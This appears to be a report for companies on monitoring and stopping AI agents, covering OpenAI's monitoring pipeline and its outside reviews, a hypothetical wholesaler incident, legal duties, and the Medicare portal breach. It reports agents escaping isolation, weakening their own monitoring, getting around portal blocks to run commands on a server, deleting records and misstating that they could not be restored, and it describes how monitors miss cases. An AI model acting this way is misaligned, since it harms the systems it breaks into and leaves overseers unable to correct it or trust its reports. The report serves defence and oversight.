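| Model-based reviewer | Recent conversation, written reasoning and tool use | For internal coding, after each turn and whenever the agent condenses its earlier work | Suspicious cases go to an investigating agent |
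| Investigating agent | The agent's wider history and the purpose of the task | After the reviewer flags a case | A further check or an alert to staff |
| Automated investigation | Network logs, system records and past incidents | For sensitive work, such as training and internal coding | A decision on whether to alert staff |

The probes are small programs that check the numbers a model computes as it works for signs of misconduct. They take little compute to run, and OpenAI sets them to catch as much as possible, even if that causes false alarms. Frontier training runs and internal coding sessions go straight to the second review without being probed.

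OpenAI still doesn't know how well the probes detect unfamiliar kinds of misconduct, so it also sends on the random 5%. That sample is likely to reveal common failures but can easily miss rare ones. If ten out-of-scope sessions got past the probes, there would be only about a 40% chance that the sample included any of them.

The investigating agent can run code in an isolated environment to check its conclusions. OpenAI uses one investigator for security incidents that may need intervention and another for behaviour that researchers should study, so staff are not woken at night for behaviour that is interesting but harmless. The later comparison with network logs provides the kind of independent evidence needed in the base-rate example.

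High-priority security alerts usually reach OpenAI's security and training teams within 15 minutes, and some critical alerts pause the work automatically. But Diario TI reports that false alarms have kept the company from sending urgent alerts around the clock for all its work. Only alerts about frontier training can go to a responder at any hour. Alerts for most other activity are limited to office hours, and OpenAI has turned off urgent alerts for internal coding sessions.

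Internal coding is the part of OpenAI's work most like an ordinary company's use of agents, so a company shouldn't assume it could match the 15-minute figure. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* ("OpenAI Reveals a Loss-of-Control Scare"), OpenAI's staff can give internal models access to Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure, and the company relies more on real-time monitoring when they do. OpenAI is working on a safeguard that would pause an agent if nobody dismissed a critical alert within 30 minutes.

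If nobody checks on an agent for 15 minutes, it could make 450 tool calls at a rate of one every two seconds. In November, OpenAI introduced Control Room, a service that can stop a research job when a monitor requests it. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that the model stops producing output within 35 seconds of the decision to intervene. That figure excludes the time needed to detect a problem, which still accounts for most of the delay.

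To test the expanded system, OpenAI replayed the recorded behaviour from the Hugging Face attack. The system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped their isolated environment, and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI believes responders would have had time to stop the attack.

The replay is encouraging, but it was an easy test because OpenAI had strengthened the system after the attack and knew what kind of behaviour to look for. A monitor so sensitive that it flagged thousands of harmless sessions would also have caught the agents, and Diario TI notes that OpenAI published no detection rates. The timing also depends on someone recognising the alert as serious and acting on it.

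A live case in September is better evidence, because nobody knew about it in advance. A model in training found a way to reach the internet from an environment that was meant to be isolated. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person started reviewing the alert three minutes later. But this is one success, and it happened during frontier training, where urgent alerts have the widest coverage.

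### Outside checks

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies how to control them, tested OpenAI's monitoring between 21 July and 11 August. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that each sent one researcher, who could examine internal code and documents. The researchers found several weaknesses, including ways for an agent to avoid monitoring. They examined the system as it stood on 21 July, so their findings don't show how well the expanded version works.

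They also estimated that only 75% to 94% of OpenAI's internal traffic from its stronger models was eligible for monitoring, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system*. Coverage can matter as much as accuracy. In the base-rate example, a monitor that covered only this share of sessions would catch between 68 and 85 of the 100 out-of-scope sessions instead of 90, even if the unmonitored sessions were no riskier. OpenAI says it now monitors all internal coding traffic and every evaluation of its most capable models.

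The evaluators have not checked OpenAI's repairs. OpenAI first told them it had fixed every weakness affecting its live safeguards. Diario TI reports that METR corrected its statement on 29 October, and that OpenAI now says it has fixed most of these weaknesses and is still working on one. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a summary from which the company could remove sensitive information.

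According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three outside researchers investigated the Hugging Face attack at OpenAI for a total of six days. METR says that, apart from the exceptions it notes, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. This arrangement gives outsiders far more evidence than a press release would, but the company under review still controls the building and the records.

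OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as outside assessors. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, METR will assess monitoring during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Apollo will examine whether existing safeguards would detect a model covertly working against its developers. Results from a training run may not apply to agents that answer email and edit code in an office.

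During internal coding tasks at OpenAI, agents have weakened the monitoring meant for them, as Ghaffary (2026) reports in *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior*. A company should therefore keep an agent's logs and monitoring settings where the agent has no permission to change them, and raise an alert if the logs stop arriving.

### Other developers and enterprise products

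Other developers have published parts of their own monitoring systems. According to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026*, Anthropic's activation probes examine both the request and the answer for signs of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, while Google DeepMind's examine only the request and focus on cyberattacks. Both are meant to catch people who misuse a model, so they could easily miss an agent that exceeds its scope during an ordinary request.

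Goodfire has built probes for reward hacking, which is closer to the problem of out-of-scope agents. It reports a clear internal signal accompanying the behaviour, so a probe might work even when the model's written reasoning looks harmless. A company that uses a model on a supplier's servers usually can't run such probes itself, because it has no access to the model's internal activity.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment of agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models. Most employers could not get such access from a supplier, so they depend on the published findings of these assessments.

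Enterprise customers can get only some of OpenAI's monitoring. For certain uses of OpenAI's most capable models, the system can pause a conversation and automatically alert the customer's security team. It doesn't routinely pass cases to OpenAI's staff, so the customer needs someone to respond. Diario TI reports that the monitoring covers only one of OpenAI's two main interfaces for connecting software to its models. The monitor may have less context if OpenAI has agreed not to retain the customer's data.

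DTEX recommends "guardian agents", a term from the research firm Gartner for systems that supervise other agents and can block risky actions. DTEX's description covers the right functions, including attribution and continuous monitoring, but gives no detection or false-alarm rates. It also says that guardian agents need oversight, which is sensible because a guardian that can block any action has broad access itself.

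A buyer can measure the detection rate and false alerts that the vendor leaves out. The security team could stage 100 harmless out-of-scope sessions, such as an assistant opening a decoy salary file during an unrelated task, and count how many the product catches. If it catches 90, the true detection rate for similar sessions is probably between 82% and 95%. The team should also count the false alerts in a normal week, since that number determines how many analysts it will need.

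## Stopping an assistant and deciding who answers for it

When an alert turns out to be correct, someone has to stop the assistant, limit the damage and work out what happened. Suppose an employee at a wholesaler asks an agent to merge duplicate customer accounts and email the customers whose account numbers change. The agent treats branches of the same firm as duplicates, although each branch has its own contract and credit limit. Starting at 1:20 p.m., it merges 400 accounts into others and deletes the originals. It schedules the merge to repeat every night and passes the list of customers to an email agent. A monitor raises an alert at 2:10 p.m., when the email agent has sent 150 of the 400 messages.

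### The response to an alert

An analyst should pause the agent through the software that runs it, not by typing "stop" into the chat. The model may not act on a typed message, or may not process it until the current step ends. Pausing is usually better than ending the session, because ending it may delete the text the model was working from. Neither cancels a command the agent has already sent. For example, if the agent has sent a database a command to delete accounts, the deletions may continue for a while.

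It makes sense to pause an assistant automatically after the most serious alerts. An assistant making one tool call every two seconds could make 27,000 calls in the 15 hours that companies in the Trellix survey took to detect and respond to an incident. A mistaken pause is also easy to undo.

The company then revokes the agent's credentials, including those the company issued, any the agent found in files and any keys it created itself. If the agent shares a service account with other programs, revoking its credentials is more disruptive than pausing it.

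Closing the employee's account may be the wrong way to do all this. It wouldn't stop the email agent, which has a service account, and it might not stop the nightly merge, which now runs inside the database. It would also lock out the employee, who knows what she asked for and which accounts really were duplicates. In some systems, closing an account starts a countdown to deleting its mailbox and files, which investigators may need. If the agent works through her session, the analyst has to end that session, but she can sign in again without the agent. Suspending her account is the right step if someone may have stolen it or she may be using the agent to do harm.

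The analyst also has to find any work that the agent started or handed to others. She can start with the record of tool calls, which should list each scheduled job, shared link, mail-forwarding rule and message to another agent. Each of these may have started something else, so she has to keep following them until nothing new turns up. If she looked no further than the first agent in this case, the other 250 emails would still go out and the merge would run again overnight.

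The team should copy the database before anyone reverses the changes, because repairs can overwrite evidence. The wholesaler could restore its 1 p.m. backup, but it would lose 70 minutes of orders from every other customer. Restoring the 400 accounts one by one would keep those orders, but it would take longer, and staff would have to work out which branch had placed each order that arrived after the merge.

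Some actions can't be fully reversed.

| Action | What the company can do | What it can't undo |
|---|---|---|
| Delete records | Restore them from a backup that the agent couldn't change | The loss of anything newer than the backup |
| Email a confidential file to an outsider | Ask the recipient to delete it | What the recipient has already read or copied |
| Upload a password | Replace the password | Anything a thief did with it first |
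| Pay the wrong supplier | Ask the supplier or the bank to return the money | The loss, if neither agrees |
| Publish code or a post | Take it down | Copies that other people have made |

A company could require approval for the actions in this table and let the agent do most other things without asking. It could also delay deletions, as Railway does. For example, the agent could mark accounts for deletion, and the company could delete them a week later.

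Finally, the team needs to preserve the rest of the evidence. It may have little time, because suppliers often delete session records after a fixed period. In the earlier inventory example, the supplier kept the full text for only 30 days. The company should ask the supplier to keep the session records longer, and it should also store its own copy.

### What an investigator needs

An investigator needs the employee's request to the agent and the standing instructions from the developer and the employer. Because files and web pages change, the investigator also needs a copy of the material the agent read, saved at the time. Tool calls and their results show what the agent did and in what order. The model version may show that the supplier had just updated the model. The settings show which tools the agent had, whether it had to ask for approval and whether it carried over notes from earlier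 sessions.

In the wholesaler's case, the standing instructions might tell the agent to treat accounts with the same tax number as duplicates. If all branches of a firm share a tax number, the agent was following the company's rule when it deleted their accounts, and the company needs to correct that rule. Someone who looked only at the deletions would probably blame the model.

If an employee had merged the accounts, the investigator would interview her and could compare her version with her manager's. She might lie, but she would remember what she did, and perhaps a phone call that no system recorded. When an investigator asks an assistant why it deleted the accounts, the model generates a new answer from the text it has at that moment. It can't look back at the computation behind the earlier step, and in a new session it may not have the record of that step either.

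An assistant's explanation of how it reached an answer can be plausible and wrong. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how one of the company's models added 36 and 59. The model estimated the total and worked out the last digit in parallel. When the researchers asked how it had reached the answer, it described the school method of carrying the one.

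An assistant can also be wrong about the damage it has caused. In 2025, the Replit agent deleted the records of a customer, Jason Lemkin, and told him that he couldn't restore them. Lemkin reported that he tried the restore function anyway and it worked. A response team should check such claims in the affected system before acting on them.

A rerun is better evidence than an explanation, but it may turn out differently. Models usually choose their words with some randomness, the supplier may have replaced the model, and the customer database has changed since the original run. A few reruns without an error also prove little. If a model wrongly merges branches in 5% of runs, the investigator would need 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the error at least once.

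### Who answers when nobody approved the step

Pogorelec notes that agents can make decisions that no human individually approved, which leaves it unclear who is responsible for the outcome. The wholesaler faces this problem because nobody told the agent to merge separate branches. It has to decide who explains the incident, who pays and who, if anyone, should face discipline, and these may be different people.

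The employee gave an ordinary instruction and had little reason to expect this result. If the company punished her, her colleagues would be less likely to report the next incident. She would deserve some of the blame if she had seen the branches on the agent's list and let it continue, or had switched off an approval prompt that company policy required.

The owner named in the inventory is in a better position to answer for what the agent did. He let it delete accounts and schedule jobs, when he could have had it only mark accounts for deletion. He can explain and change those choices, even though he didn't approve this merge. But it would be unfair to hold him responsible for settings he can't change, or for 200 agents he has no time to review.

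Companies often expect the security chief to answer for an incident like this. The wholesaler's security chief can't be expected to know which branches have separate contracts. She should answer for the general controls, such as whether the monitor covered this agent, whether anyone on duty could pause it and whether its credentials gave it access to the backups. In the Trellix survey, 74% of security chiefs said their board doesn't clearly understand insider risk. If she asked for money to fix one of these controls and the board refused, the board should answer for that decision.

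The supplier is usually the only one that can retrain the model. It should answer for the error if an unannounced update caused it or if its product exceeded a limit the wholesaler had set. It would have a good defence if the wholesaler's rule about tax numbers caused the error. Supplier contracts commonly cap damages, so the wholesaler may bear most of the loss even when the supplier is at fault.

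For the company's own purposes, the most sensible default is that the assistant's owner answers for it. Someone else should lead the investigation, because it has to examine the owner's decisions too.

### Legal duties of companies that use AI

A customer who loses money because of the merge will probably claim against the wholesaler, and it's doubtful that the wholesaler could blame the agent. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a chatbot had wrongly told a passenger he could claim a bereavement fare after his trip. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia understood the airline to be arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected that argument and ordered Air Canada to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees. The decision doesn't bind other courts, and the chatbot had only given a wrong answer, but a company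 seems to have even less excuse when it has given an agent the power to act.

Article 26 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets duties for deployers, the organisations that use an AI system under their own authority. It covers only high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess whether someone can repay a loan. Most coding and document assistants are therefore not covered, but one could be if a company started using it to rank applicants.

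A deployer of a high-risk system must follow the supplier's instructions for use, monitor the system and assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If the deployer has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and promptly inform the supplier and the authorities. After a serious incident, it must inform the supplier immediately and then the authorities. It must also keep any of the system's automatic logs that it controls for at least six months.

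These duties were due to apply from August 2026. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

European data protection law already applies when an agent sends personal data to the wrong person. The company generally has 72 hours after becoming aware of the disclosure to notify the regulator, unless the disclosure is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The company can supply details later, so it can't wait until it has finished investigating. A supplier that handles the data for the company must tell the company about the disclosure without undue delay.

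### The Medicare portal case

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI was evaluating an unreleased model and had asked it about government spending on medicines for skin conditions in parts of Victoria. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI sends staggeringly casual email to Australian government*, the agent was supposed to find the answer in public statistics.

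Documents tabled in the Australian parliament in November give the fullest timeline. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that the agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. The agent first failed to get non-public data from another health agency, then turned to the Medicare portal, which also blocked some of its requests. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the agent "found a way around those blocks", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

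The agent had found that it could run instructions on the server through the portal's public reporting page, without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, personal information or credentials.

| Date in Australia | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June, 4–5 a.m. (18 June in the United States) | The agent gets into the portal |
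| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach |
| 10 September, 2:42 a.m. | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare |
| 11 September, 2:12 p.m. | The agency's security staff start to assess the email |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the flaw, inform the Australian Signals Directorate and take the portal offline |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the breach |
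| 24 September | Albanese announces it publicly |
| 6 October | OpenAI appears before a parliamentary inquiry |

**Detection** took about eight weeks. By then the agent's session was over, so OpenAI had nothing to pause, and a supplier that kept records for only 30 days would already have deleted the evidence. OpenAI found the breach only because it was reviewing billions of old runs after the attack on Hugging Face. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at the hearing that the breach might never have come to light without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. The government was also due to investigate why its own systems had missed the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

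OpenAI said it was spending more than US$500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of old records. A company with fewer agents could instead raise an alert when a system refuses an agent several times and the agent then gets in by another route. This pattern matches what happened here, but the alert would produce some false alarms because an agent may only be correcting a mistyped request.

**Notification** took another four weeks. TechRadar considers this the most significant delay, although detection took nearly twice as long. The notification delay was easier to avoid. Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts first. A premature warning can send a security team after the wrong problem, but Services Australia had to confirm the flaw itself anyway, and an earlier email would have let it start sooner. In the meantime, anyone else could have used the same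 flaw.

OpenAI also chose a poor channel, emailing a public tip-off address that Services Australia checked once a day. A weekend followed, and the portal stayed online for more than five days after the email arrived. OpenAI had missed a more direct opportunity on 1 September, when its chief executive, Sam Altman, met Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles and didn't raise the breach, according to Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei* ("The Height of Irony"). In KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, Kwon says staff had seen the breach as a technical matter and wanted to contact their technical counterparts.

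Services Australia could have acted faster too. It rated the incident as low in impact, which was reasonable as a measure of the harm, but an agent that had broken into one government website might have tried others. Nine days after the email arrived, the agency's staff still hadn't told the AI Safety Institute. In 2024, auditors found its arrangements for managing cyber incidents only "partly effective" (GovTech Review, *Some agencies unprepared for a significant cyber incident*, 2024).

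Marles first said that the agent's contact with three other agencies appeared "entirely normal". OpenAI later disclosed that its agents had used an exposed access key for a Victorian health reporting system and worked out non-public details of a New South Wales fire database. Early notices are useful partly because they prompt others to check, but the sender should state what it hasn't yet established.

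Kwon apologised at the hearing and said OpenAI would now notify affected organisations immediately, even with partial information. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that the company is reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025. Kwon also said real-time monitoring had let OpenAI warn the New South Wales government of another breach within 48 hours. That is much faster than 84 days, but it is a single case, reported by OpenAI itself.

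Nobody has faced charges. The Australian Federal Police opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, from the news aggregator Head Topics. The article also says the agent broke no current law, but this is less certain. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that Albanese gave no direct answer when reporters asked whether OpenAI had avoided charges because the agent had broken no law.

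On 10 November, the government accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the case. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) quotes several. One is that the government consider requiring AI safety incidents to be reported within a fixed time. Another suggested measure is legal protection for developers that promptly report incidents and near misses, which would reduce their incentive to keep quiet.

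The review also proposed an offence for a company that develops a model and "fails to take reasonable steps to prevent" the harm the model does. Prosecutors could then bring a case without showing that anyone at the company had intended or approved the agent's actions. The proposal concerns developers, so it would not cover the wholesaler, which only uses an agent. The government plans to introduce AI legislation in 2027 but has not yet decided what form any criminal offence would take.
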